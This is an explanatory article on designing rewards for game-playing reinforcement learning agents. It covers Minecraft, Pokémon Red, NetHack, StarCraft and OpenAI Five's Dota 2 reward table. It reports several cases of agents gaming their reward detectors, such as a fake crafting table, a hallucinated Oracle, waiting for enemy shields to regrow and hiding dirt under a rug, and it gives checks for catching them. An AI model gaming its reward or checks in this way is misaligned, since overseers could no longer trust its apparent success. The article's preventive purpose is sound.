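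The rule for ending an episode can keep an agent from earning the reward for a milestone. The environment that the researchers adapted ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes fell to the ground instead of going straight into the inventory, and the episode then ended before the agent could pick it up and earn the reward. The researchers changed the rule so that an episode ends only when the player dies or after 30 minutes.

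### Diamonds in 2026

By late 2026, language-model agents could reach diamonds without any training on a Minecraft reward, but their success depended heavily on their tools. Many of these agents call ready-made functions such as "mine this block", which find the block by reading the game's data, even if it is buried out of sight. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools with ones that know only what the agent has seen or touched. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of one-hour runs with tools that read hidden data, but in 32% to 40% with the restricted tools. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of runs with the restricted tools.

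These rates aren't comparable with the almost 20% that Baker and colleagues' agent reached, because that agent had only ten minutes and used a keyboard and mouse.

Yi and colleagues use milestones to measure an agent's progress, not to train it. They list 22 milestones on the way to the game's final area, with values from 10 to 300. An agent's result is the highest value among the milestones it has reached. Because the values aren't added up, an agent gains nothing by going back for an easy milestone. The values are the designers' own choice, so Yi and colleagues also report how many runs reached each milestone.

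Other recent work uses milestones differently. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns the diamond task from recorded play alone. In test runs, it receives task prompts in a fixed order. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides mining a diamond into 10 milestones and adds 14 more for killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, but notes that an agent need not complete them strictly in order.

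### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, has a story in place of a crafting tree. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on roughly the first fifth of the game with four kinds of reward:

- **Events:** 2 points for each important battle, conversation or step in the story.
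- **Exploration:** 0.005 points for each new map coordinate in an episode. (An earlier Pokémon agent, rewarded for new screen images, stood watching animated flowers.)
- **Healing:** 2.5 points for restoring one creature from no health to full health, and proportionally less for a smaller gain.
- **Levels:** half a point for each level that the team gains, falling to an eighth of a point once the team's combined level passes 22.

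The agent earns a reward only once for each event and coordinate, and the level reward shrinks after a certain point. The healing reward has no limit and, unlike Crafter's health reward, has no matching penalty for losing health.

Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to exploit the healing reward. They fought wild Zubats in a cave, where each side used a move that drained the other's health to restore its own. The fights went on almost endlessly, so the agents kept earning rewards for healing. These agents healed about 399 times per episode on average, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle, and none of them reached the next city. A matching penalty for lost health would have removed most of the net reward from these fights.

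Pleines and colleagues also tested the agents without the healing reward. This helped the Bulbasaur agents, 26% of which then reached the city. But the Squirtle agents won their second gym battle only 7% of the time, down from 27%. They had stopped visiting the centres where players heal their teams. These centres also serve as restart points after a defeat, so the agents had to walk back from the start of the game each time they lost.

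*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes related problems in Pokémon Red, where trained agents often repeat actions in loops, keep opening menus or wander aimlessly. The system gives a dense reward for early tasks, such as leaving the player's house and winning the first battle against a rival, and adds mechanisms against loops and repeated button presses.

The behavior of Pleines and colleagues' agents depended heavily on the size of the exploration reward. Without this reward, the agents visited about 35 coordinates and reached no milestones. With ten times the normal reward, they did little besides explore, avoided battles and menus to save time, and beat the first gym leader in only 4% of episodes. They even visited fewer coordinates than agents with the normal reward, about 3,300 compared with 4,300. Each completed event extends the episode by 2,048 steps, and progress in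 the story opens new areas, so agents that ignored events probably had less time and fewer places to explore.

Removing the level reward, by contrast, increased the average number of milestones from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 7. The results varied too much between runs to prove that the level reward was harmful, but there is little sign that it helped.

Discounting caused a subtler problem. When Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first creature, it always chose Charmander, which was one step closer, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader. With a discount factor of 0.997, walking one more step reduces the value of the 2-point event reward by 0.006 points. The 2 points for beating the gym leader, more than 3,000 steps later, are worth only about 0.00024 at the moment of choice, roughly 1/25 of what the agent would lose by taking the extra step.

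Giving every event the same reward can also lead agents to skip important ones. A gym badge earned 2 points, the same as an optional potion, so agents often skipped the difficult second gym and continued to the next city. In Pokémon Red, a player needs that gym's badge to cut down the tree that blocks the third gym, and none of the agents got past the tree. Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need stronger rewards.

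Another approach is to simplify the route. In *The Environment*, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), who wanted to train an agent on the whole game, graphed which objectives depend on which. For example, the player must gain the ability to cross water and defeat the gym leader Koga, in either order, before getting a key from an abandoned mansion. They then chose a route through the graph that made success more likely. They started every episode after an early delivery errand, partly to guarantee that the agent would have a creature able to learn the tree-cutting move.

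Their agent can beat the game, but it still relies on scripts for some parts. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, they report winning runs with each script removed individually, but no run stable enough to show that the agent can win without any of them.

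## Making sure the detector registers only the real achievement

An agent earns the reward for an achievement when a piece of code, the detector, registers the achievement. The detector might check the inventory for a crafting table, or the screen for a particular character. Anything that passes the check earns the reward, even if the agent has not done what the designer intended.

### What a detector can read

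Most detectors in games read the game's memory, a log of events, the inventory or the screen, and each of these sources can be misleading in a different way.

| Source | Example | How it can register a false achievement | How it can miss a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | The player's map position in Pokémon Red | The designer has misunderstood what a variable means | The variable changes and changes back between two checks |
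| Event log | Minecraft's count of items crafted | The agent undoes the event and repeats it | The agent gets the item in some other way |
| Inventory | The number of crafting tables held | An item appears without any crafting | The agent uses the item up between two checks |
| Screen | A character standing next to the player in NetHack | Something else looks the same | A menu or another object covers it |

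Reading the game's memory is usually the most exact way to detect an achievement, if the designer can access it and knows what the variables mean. If the game's internals can't be inspected, the screen is often the only source available.

The detector can use information the agent never sees, because the reward function is outside the agent. In the Minecraft environment that Baker and colleagues built, each step returned game statistics, the inventory contents and whether a menu was open, but the agent received only the screen image.

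### States and events

A designer also must choose whether to detect a state, such as "the agent has a crafting table", or an event, such as "the agent has just crafted a table". A state detector counts a table taken from a village house the same as one made from planks, which is fine if the designer only wants the agent to have a working table. A detector for crafting events would not count the table from the village, and it would also have withheld the reward for sticks from the agent that got them by breaking leaves.

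A detector can also reward the same achievement more than once. Suppose it fires whenever the number of diamonds in the inventory goes up. Minecraft players can drop an item and pick it up again, and the reward for diamonds in the diamond pickaxe task had no cap, so the agent would earn 8/3 points each time it picked up a diamond it had dropped.

To avoid rewarding the same diamond twice, the designer could give a reward only when the agent's number of diamonds passes its highest value so far. But an agent that uses three diamonds to make a pickaxe would then get no reward for the next three it collects, because they only bring the count back to its old maximum. Counting the diamond ore the agent mines avoids both problems, unless the agent has an enchanted tool that lets it pick up the ore whole, put it back and mine it again.

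Agents found a loophole of this kind in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from StarCraft II. Its designers wanted agents to defeat the enemy, but they rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that grow back. Dharna and colleagues report that agents spared these units when they could have killed them, waited for the shields to recover and attacked again, which did real damage and earned more reward.

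A detector may also need to check who caused the event. In early experiments with the same battles, the agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well enough to earn the reward, so rewards rose as if the agents were learning to win. The researchers changed the boundary rule so that the built-in AI no longer intervened.

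### Why training finds false positives

A detector gives a false positive when it fires although the achievement has not happened, and a false negative when it misses an achievement that has happened. The Minecraft environment that ended an episode before the agent could pick up its diamond produced false negatives.

A false positive that occurs in one out of 10,000 human games looks negligible, but training can make it common. Suppose an agent's honest attempts succeed in 1% of episodes, and a trick that fools the detector succeeds in 30%. If the agent tries the trick in a fraction x of its episodes, its expected reward is

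0.30x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.29x

This rises with x, so the agent does best by using the trick every time.

Training can reinforce the trick only after the agent finds it by chance, but a long training run provides many chances. A fault that an agent triggers once in 100,000 episodes would occur about 13 times in the 1.3 million episodes of the diamond pickaxe training. A designer who watched 1,000 episodes beforehand would have a 99% chance of not seeing it.

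False negatives are less dangerous if they are random. If a detector misses one diamond in five, the average reward per diamond falls by a fifth, but the agent can still learn to find them. Systematic misses do more harm, because an agent has no reason to keep using a good method that is never rewarded. When in doubt, a designer should usually choose the stricter detector, as long as the agent can still trigger it often enough to learn.

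### A crafting table that nobody crafted

In Minecraft, a player can make simple items by opening the inventory and clicking on a recipe. The game moves the ingredients into a crafting grid, and the player takes out the finished item. Dharna and colleagues describe how an agent in the diamond pickaxe project clicked on a recipe and closed the inventory before the grid had filled. The item then showed up in the inventory, although the agent had crafted nothing and used no materials.

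The reward function registered that the agent had obtained a crafting table, even though the game did not count a crafting event and the agent could not use the item. The agent learned to collect the reward this way, and without a real table it could not make a wooden pickaxe.

Discounting made the false table attractive. A proficient player needs about 970 actions to make a real table. With a discount factor of 0.999, the reward of 1 for making it is worth about 0.38 at the start of the episode. If the trick takes 100 actions, the reward for the false table is worth about 0.90.

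The agent was also rewarded for only one table. If the false table used up that reward, a real table would earn nothing by itself. It would only help the agent earn rewards for later items, such as a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone and a stone pickaxe. An agent that rarely gets those items has little experience of their rewards, so they do little to change its policy.

This happened to the agent that started from general imitation of online videos, but not to the agent with an extra round of imitation on early-game videos. The researchers hypothesize that the second agent had a stronger habit of gathering materials and crafting properly.

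Baker and colleagues' measurements of a larger version of these models fit that explanation. Before any reinforcement learning, the general model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for human players. After the extra imitation, it made 2.5 times as many tables and 6.1 times as many planks. An agent that makes real tables more often has more chances to make tools, and an episode with tools earns much more reward than one with only a false table.

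The extra imitation kept the agent from triggering the fault, but the fault remained in the reward function, and another agent with weaker crafting habits could trigger it. A detector that required a crafting event would have fixed this, but it would also have ignored items that the agent got in other ways.

It is unclear how much the fault held the first agent back. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers believe the fault was the main reason that training from the general model failed to reach even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But in 2022 Baker and colleagues thought the likely cause was the low chance of smelting an ingot, where this agent got stuck. The agent had already mined iron ore, which takes a stone pickaxe, so if that result is right, it had working tools. The two accounts may describe different training runs.

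### The hallucinated Oracle

A standard NetHack task is to find the Oracle, a character who lives in the dungeon. Facebook AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes the task as reaching an important landmark that appears four to nine levels down. The detector, however, checked whether a character near the player looked like the Oracle.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the reward for this task and a second reward based on a language model's preferences. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. The new agent appeared to succeed in about 30% of episodes according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. When the researchers examined its play, they found that it almost never left the first level.

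The agent survived there, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. A hallucinating player in NetHack sees every monster as a randomly chosen one, and the appearance keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stayed close without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle and the detector registered a success.

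Waiting made this unlikely match much more likely. Suppose the game picks one of 400 equally likely appearances every turn. The chance of seeing the Oracle is then 1 in 400 on any one turn, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 turns is 1 − (399/400)^200, or about 39%. Killing the monster would have ended the agent's chances until it found another one.

The researchers repaired the detector by also requiring the agent to be next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards could still complete this version, though less often.

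The new condition rules out the one trick the researchers knew about, but a detector that relies on appearance can still register a false success if something else makes a monster look like the Oracle. Reading the character's true identity from the game's memory would be safer. Checking the dungeon level would also have exposed the false successes on the first level, but an agent could pass that check by going down a few levels and hallucinating there.

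### Faults that weaker agents miss

The fault in the Oracle detector existed before Klissarov and colleagues trained their agent. Earlier algorithms had not found it, and neither did an agent that the researchers trained on the task reward alone. The explanation Dharna and colleagues report is that the language model's reward made the agent explore more, so it came across rarer parts of the game.

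This is plausible, because the trick takes considerable skill. The agent has to stay alive for a long time, beat a yellow mold and then survive next to a monster without fighting back, and a weaker agent would often die before discovering the trick. In a separate test on NetHack's score, agents trained only on the language model's reward lived longer and killed more monsters than agents trained on the score.

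An agent whose second reward came from a language model with 70 billion parameters triggered the Oracle detector much more consistently than agents whose rewards came from models with 7 or 13 billion. A designer who had tested the detector only with the smaller models could easily have missed the problem.

More skilled agents do not always cheat more. In Minecraft, the agent with better crafting habits avoided the false table because it earned more reward by playing legitimately. In the Oracle task, by contrast, a hallucinated Oracle earned the same reward as a real one without the dangerous journey.

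Chance also seems to affect whether a detector's fault shows up. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model without changing the meaning much, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle, even though the detector still had the same fault. If they had used the second wording first, they might have concluded that the detector worked.

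### Rewards for novelty

A designer who cannot list the achievements along the way may instead reward the agent for finding anything new. A simple version counts the agent's visits to each state and gives a reward of 1/√N for the Nth visit, so the first visit earns 1 point, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Counting works poorly for screen images because two images of the same place are rarely identical. One common alternative, random network distillation, trains a neural network to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the prediction error as the reward. This error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as the agent sees similar ones.

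The programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for reaching new screens. His program kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none matched closely enough, the agent earned a reward and the program added the new image to the collection.

Rewarding the agent for new images worked well at first, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. Then it got stuck in a part of the starting town where the water and flowers were animated and people walked around. Different combinations of these moving elements kept producing images that the program treated as new. The agent could earn rewards more easily by watching them than by walking to the next town.

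A small scene can produce many different images. If three people can each stand on any of ten tiles and the water has four animation frames, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 combinations. The program correctly counted such images as new, but Whidden wanted the agent to find new places, and for that purpose the program produced many false positives.

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that stays in front of a television because the picture keeps changing. Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold, so that an image had to differ more from the earlier ones to count as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map.

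A higher threshold for screen change works only if new places change the screen more than animations do. Two stretches of cave can look almost the same, so a threshold high enough to filter out a crowd of moving people might also exclude the second stretch. Pleines and colleagues instead reward reaching new map coordinates, so an agent that stands still and watches the water earns no reward.

If the exploration reward is based on coordinates, the agent earns none for returning to a familiar place, though it sometimes has to go back to do something new there. A designer could instead define novelty by the objects and events in a scene, but Dharna and colleagues warn that this may only move the problem to a higher level. For example, an agent rewarded for new conversations might look for a character who makes endless random remarks.

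### Checks to run before training

The easiest check is to run an episode in which the agent does nothing. If it earns a reward for an achievement, the detector has probably produced a false positive. With Whidden's first reward, a player standing still in the right part of town would have kept earning points. The next check is to run a random policy, because it also presses buttons at odd moments.

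The designer can then run the detector on recordings of human play and have a person mark when each achievement really happened. Comparing the two shows which detections were false and which achievements the detector missed. If all of 300 detections are real, probably fewer than 1% of the detector's detections are false. This estimate applies only to play like that in the recordings, and an agent may do things that people rarely do, such as closing the crafting menu too early or standing beside a monster for hundreds of turns while hallucinating.

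A tester should try to trigger the detector without earning the achievement, for example by closing menus halfway through, dropping items and picking them up again, letting the character die, or walking out of the permitted area. The tester should also try every effect that changes what the player sees. If the detector reads a variable or a log, the designer can search the game's code for everything that changes that variable or writes to that log.

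A second source of information can catch errors that the first misses. Making a crafting table in Minecraft uses four planks, so the program can check whether four planks disappeared when the table appeared. If they did not, it can withhold the reward and save a recording for someone to inspect. This will sometimes deny the agent a reward for a real table, such as one taken from a village, but these cases are easy to recognise on the recording.

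The designer should also test the timing of the check by completing each achievement on the last step of an episode and confirming that the reward arrives before the game resets. Another useful test is to start an episode with the target item already in the inventory and see whether the detector rewards it.

Dharna and colleagues advise against trusting a newly designed objective, even after extensive testing. A detector, like a game's score, needs to be checked again for a stronger agent. The Oracle case shows that it also needs rechecking when the designer adds another reward, even if the detector's code stays the same.

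## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

An agent learns little from an achievement it almost never reaches, even with a reliable detector. The designer can also reward each step on the way. If a random player completes the first step in one episode out of ten, the agent gets its first reward after about 10 episodes and can learn that step before it has to find the second.

Intermediate rewards also help an agent tell its good actions from its bad ones. In a long game of Dota 2, a single reward at the end gives almost no clue which actions won the game, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. When a reward arrives two seconds after an attack, only a few actions could have caused it.

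Reward shaping can change which behavior is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture on the standard remedy, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, earning a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

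### A lap race

Here is a small race with the same fault. A boat starts at A and passes checkpoints B, C and D, one per move. From D it can cross the finish line, which earns 10 points and ends the episode, or turn back to A and go around again. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the prize is the only reward, finishing has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 and circling has a return of 0. If the designer adds 2 points for reaching each checkpoint, finishing has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 7.29 = 12.71. A boat that circles earns 5.42 on its first lap, and each later lap counts for 0.9⁴ = 0.656 times as much as the one before. Its total return is 5.42 / (1 − 0.656) = 15.76, so the best policy is to circle forever, much as the boat did in CoastRunners.

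The designer could reward each checkpoint only once per episode, which would stop the circling. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which course of play is best. Suppose the boat can earn a bonus of 5 by reaching an island on its second move, and the detour adds four moves to the race. The delay lowers the value of the prize by 2.51, from 7.29 to 4.78, but the bonus adds 4.5, so the best policy now includes the detour. Bonuses that the agent earns at every step are even riskier, because they can favor longer episodes.

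### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that avoids these problems. The designer picks a function Φ (phi), called the potential, which assigns a number to every state of the game. Higher numbers usually mean that the agent is closer to its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the normal reward plus

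F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever function the designer picks, the policies that were optimal without F are still optimal with it, and no others become optimal.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to a final state s_T. Discounting each F like any other reward, the agent receives in total

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

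The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. What remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is 0, F adds −Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent cannot influence the state it starts in, so this amount is the same for every policy and the ranking of policies does not change. The differences in return also stay the same, so a policy that was 1 point short of the best is still 1 point short.

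The argument also works from any later state. In a given state, shaping lowers the expected return of every action by Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. This is true even if the agent can't see what Φ measures, so a designer can compute the potential from a full map while the agent sees only a small part of it.

In the lap race, let the potentials of A, B, C and D be 0, 2, 4 and 6, and let the finish have potential 0.

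| Move | Checkpoint bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| B to C | 2 | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 |
| C to D | 2 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 |
| D to the finish | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |
| D back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 |

With the prize included, finishing has a return of 1.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.81 × 1.4 + 0.729 × (10 − 6) = 7.29, the same as without shaping. A lap that ends back at A has a return of 1.8 + 1.44 + 1.134 − 4.374 = 0. The boat still gets an early reward for moving forward, but it loses all of it when it turns back.

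Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make a worse policy optimal in some games. A plain bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to check that game to find out.

### The end of an episode

The term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains after the cancellation, so in episodes of finite length every final state needs a potential of 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. This is easy to get wrong because the natural choice is to give the final state the potential of the position the agent was in.

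Suppose the boat can also sink at D, which ends the race, and the designer leaves the sunk boat with D's potential of 6. Sinking then has a return of 0.9⁴ × 6 = 3.9. If the prize for finishing were 5 instead of 10, finishing would have a return of 3.6, and the best policy would be to sink. The potential therefore has to drop to 0 when the boat sinks, and also at a time limit if training treats it as the end of an episode.

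Under this condition, a designer could use the number of milestones reached so far as the potential, but the agent would lose all of that reward at the end of the episode. The milestones would therefore only guide it towards some other reward, such as one for the diamond. In Crafter, where unlocking achievements is itself the goal, this would leave the agent with almost nothing to maximize.

### Choosing the potential

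The theorem holds for any potential Φ, including a useless one. The agent gets no guidance if Φ is the same in every state except the final ones, and it gets bad guidance if Φ is higher in the wrong states.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from each state. In the lap race, its values are 7.29 at A, 8.1 at B, 9 at C and 10 at D. With these potentials, every correct move gives a total reward of 0, including the move across the finish line, while turning back at D gives 0.9 × 7.29 − 10 = −3.44. The agent can recognize the mistake from the next reward, without waiting for the race to end.

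A designer who knew the optimal values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of them. Klassen describes two such estimates from the original experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a grid to a goal and loses 1 point per step. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so it makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move. The estimated value of a position is therefore minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

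In the second experiment, the agent must pick up four flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential is −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of how many steps the whole trip takes. If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start and −15 after three flags. A designer could build a potential for a crafting chain in the same way, as long as the game state records which items the agent has made. The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reports that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

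Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the expected return for each action in each state and updates these estimates, called Q-values, as the agent plays. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that adding F to the reward produces the same updates as adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values and leaving the reward alone. Under most of the usual rules for picking actions, agents trained in these two ways also behave identically.

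A potential is therefore like an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience can later correct. But if the estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal at all may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Optimistic estimates avoid this in games without randomness.

### Optimal policies and trained agents

The theorem is about optimal policies, and an agent with limited training may never reach one. During training, shaping affects which experiences the agent has and what it learns from them.

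For example, an agent might be in a dead end of a maze, 20 squares from the goal in a straight line. Its potential is minus that distance, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it stands still, it receives 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 points per step. If it takes a step back toward the exit of the dead end, it receives 0.99 × (−21) + 20 = −0.79. Standing still forever adds up to 20 points of discounted shaping reward, and so does walking to the goal. Only the reward at the goal makes walking better, and an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet received that reward.

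An agent early in training can also learn to favor dying, for a similar reason. The final state has potential 0, so an agent that dies 10 squares from the goal receives 0 − (−10) = 10 points of shaping reward on that step. This balances out over the whole episode, but the agent may not have learned that yet.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested shaping in LavaCrossing, a grid game in which the agent must get through streams of lava and sees only the squares near it. Agents given a potential based on the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal learned faster than agents without shaping, whether they saw a 7 × 7 or a 5 × 5 area. Agents given a potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, learned no faster than agents without shaping and died in lava more than twice as often early in training. Both potentials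 leave the optimal policy unchanged, so the difference comes from how well they reflect the route.

The researchers also tried a bonus that was not potential-based and that an agent could collect by moving in a cycle. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with this bonus. Even with the better potential, some agents with a 5 × 5 view got stuck in loops and never learned a similar game without lava. Adding a constant to the potential, which changes the reward for standing still, didn't fix this.

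Even an exact value function doesn't guarantee faster learning. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained agents with PPO to act as a broker in a trading game that the researchers had already solved mathematically. Using the solved values as the potential made the average reward at each step 0 for the best action and more negative for actions further from it. Five agents with shaping earned 1.57 more on average than five without, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so it is unclear whether shaping helped. Shaping also made rewards vary about 75% more from step to step, which may have offset some of the benefit.

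*RECREG* (2026), a paper on training agents under safety rules, reports that in one small grid game, learning with an automatically generated potential became slightly less stable and ended at a suboptimal policy. Another algorithm in the same game ended up playing so safely that it earned no reward.

Results from Generals.io are more encouraging. Straka and Schmid used potential-based shaping in an agent they built in 2025 because episodes were long and computing power was limited. In the later experiments by Straka and colleagues, agents with shaping led on average, but their lead was smaller after 48 hours than after 24. The lead should shrink like this if shaping mostly affects how quickly an agent learns.

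### Potentials that change during training

Some designers improve the potential while the agent learns. The guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still hold in this case, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this to keep updating a potential derived from a vision-language model.

The proof requires that the agent lose the same amount of potential on leaving a state as it gained on entering. Suppose the boat reaches B when Φ(B) is 2, and an update raises Φ(B) to 5 before the next move. If the program then subtracts 5, the terms no longer cancel and the boat loses 3 points for no reason. The program should instead subtract 2, the value of Φ(B) when the boat arrived.

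Modern training software can break the cancellation in less visible ways. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats the guarantee as conditional in systems that store old experience for reuse or rescale rewards during training. For example, stored experience may contain rewards calculated with an outdated potential. Dividing rewards by a running measure of their size may also give a gain and its matching loss different weights.

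### A correct potential on top of a faulty reward

Because shaping preserves the optimal policy, it also preserves any mistake in the original reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a 5 × 5 room with four patches of dirt and a simple sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty. The agent could carry dirt to a bin, as intended, or hide it under a rug, which produced the same sensor reading.

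Osei added a potential based on the distance to the next patch of dirt or to the bin. After 500 episodes, the agent had a sensor reading of 23, close to the maximum, but had delivered no dirt to the bin. It had covered two patches with rugs. Consistent with the theorem, the shaping had not changed the goal, since hiding dirt was already a very effective way to get a high sensor reading.

### Rewarding gains and ignoring losses

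Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover in order to damage them again. The reward had the same flaw as the bicycle agent's, because it gave points when the enemy lost shields but took none away when the shields grew back.

Suppose an enemy unit has 80 points of health and 40 points of shield, and the agent earns 1 for each point of damage. Killing the unit directly earns 120. Destroying its shield and letting it recover fully ten times before killing the unit earns 520. If the agent also loses 1 for each shield point that grows back, it earns 120 either way, so waiting has no benefit.

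Leaving out discounting, this corrected reward is the change in a potential equal to the negative of the enemy's total remaining health and shield. To satisfy the theorem, the designer would also have to set the potential to 0 at the end of the battle. An agent that loses with 50 of the enemy's points remaining would then receive those 50 points in the last step, even though it never did that damage, for a total of 120 again. This makes the shaping neutral, so the designer has to add a separate reward for winning, and that reward alone determines which policy is best.

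### OpenAI Five's reward table

Large projects often use intermediate rewards that don't meet the theorem's conditions. Berner and colleagues wrote the reward for OpenAI Five at the start of the project, using the team's knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes later. They say that it is loosely modeled on potential-based shaping and that the guarantees do not apply.

Heroes in Dota 2 earn gold and experience and use them to become stronger. The building that a team must destroy to win is called the ancient. These are some of the rewards, before several corrections:

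| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in an ancient's health, for the full amount | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1 gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Spending 1 gold on items without using the courier | 0.0006 | The hero |
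| Gaining 1 experience point | 0.002 | The hero |
| Change in own health, for the full amount | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a soldier (a "last hit") | −0.16 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero |

The gold reward is one clear departure from the theorem, because nothing cancels it when the hero later spends or loses the gold. The health reward is closer to a potential, because a hero that loses health and regains it ends up roughly even. The same gain in health is worth more when the hero is badly hurt. Going from no health to 10% is worth about 0.44 points, while going from 90% to full health is worth about 0.10.

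#### Paying twice for the same event

Kills and last hits are good for the team, but the table penalizes them because they also bring gold and experience, which it already rewards. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, those are worth 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 points, and the penalty reduces the total to 1.6. For last hits, the researchers chose the penalty so that the total came to about 0.4, so the gold and experience alone were worth about 0.56.

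Without these penalties, kills and last hits would have earned more total reward than the researchers wanted. A designer can catch such cases by listing everything an event changes in the game and adding up the resulting rewards. The table still contains some overlap. For example, a hero can earn a little more reward when it spends its gold, and destroying an ancient changes the ancient's health as well as winning the game.

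#### Subtracting the other team's reward

The first correction makes the reward zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If both teams collect the same amount of gold, these rewards cancel out. Without this correction, two copies of the agent playing against each other could both earn high returns by collecting gold peacefully and prolonging the game.

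This correction creates more overlap. When a hero dies, its penalty of −1 lowers its team's average reward by 0.2, so each of the five opposing heroes gains 0.2. The killer therefore receives 0.2 for the death in addition to the rewards for gold and experience.

#### Reducing rewards later in the game

Heroes become far more powerful during a game. One who struggles to kill a single soldier at the start may later kill many at once, so most of the reward would come from the end of the game and the agent would learn little about the opening. The researchers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

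0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. A reward counts for 60% of its original value after 10 minutes, about 22% after 30 minutes and 10% after 45 minutes. This is another reason that the guarantee fails. Health that a hero loses at the start and regains 10 minutes later earns back only 60% of what it cost.

#### Team spirit

The last correction determines how much heroes share their rewards. If ρ_i is the reward that hero i earned itself and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero receives

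r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

where τ (tau), the team spirit, is between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing. With a team spirit of 0, it keeps all 10. With 0.5, it receives 6 and each teammate receives 1. With 1, all five receive 2.

The researchers ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, because heroes should do what is best for the team. But at that setting a beginner is rewarded for many things its teammates did, which makes it harder to learn from its own actions. In their tests, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start of training, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. They started the main run at 0.3 and later raised it to 1.

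#### What a win is worth

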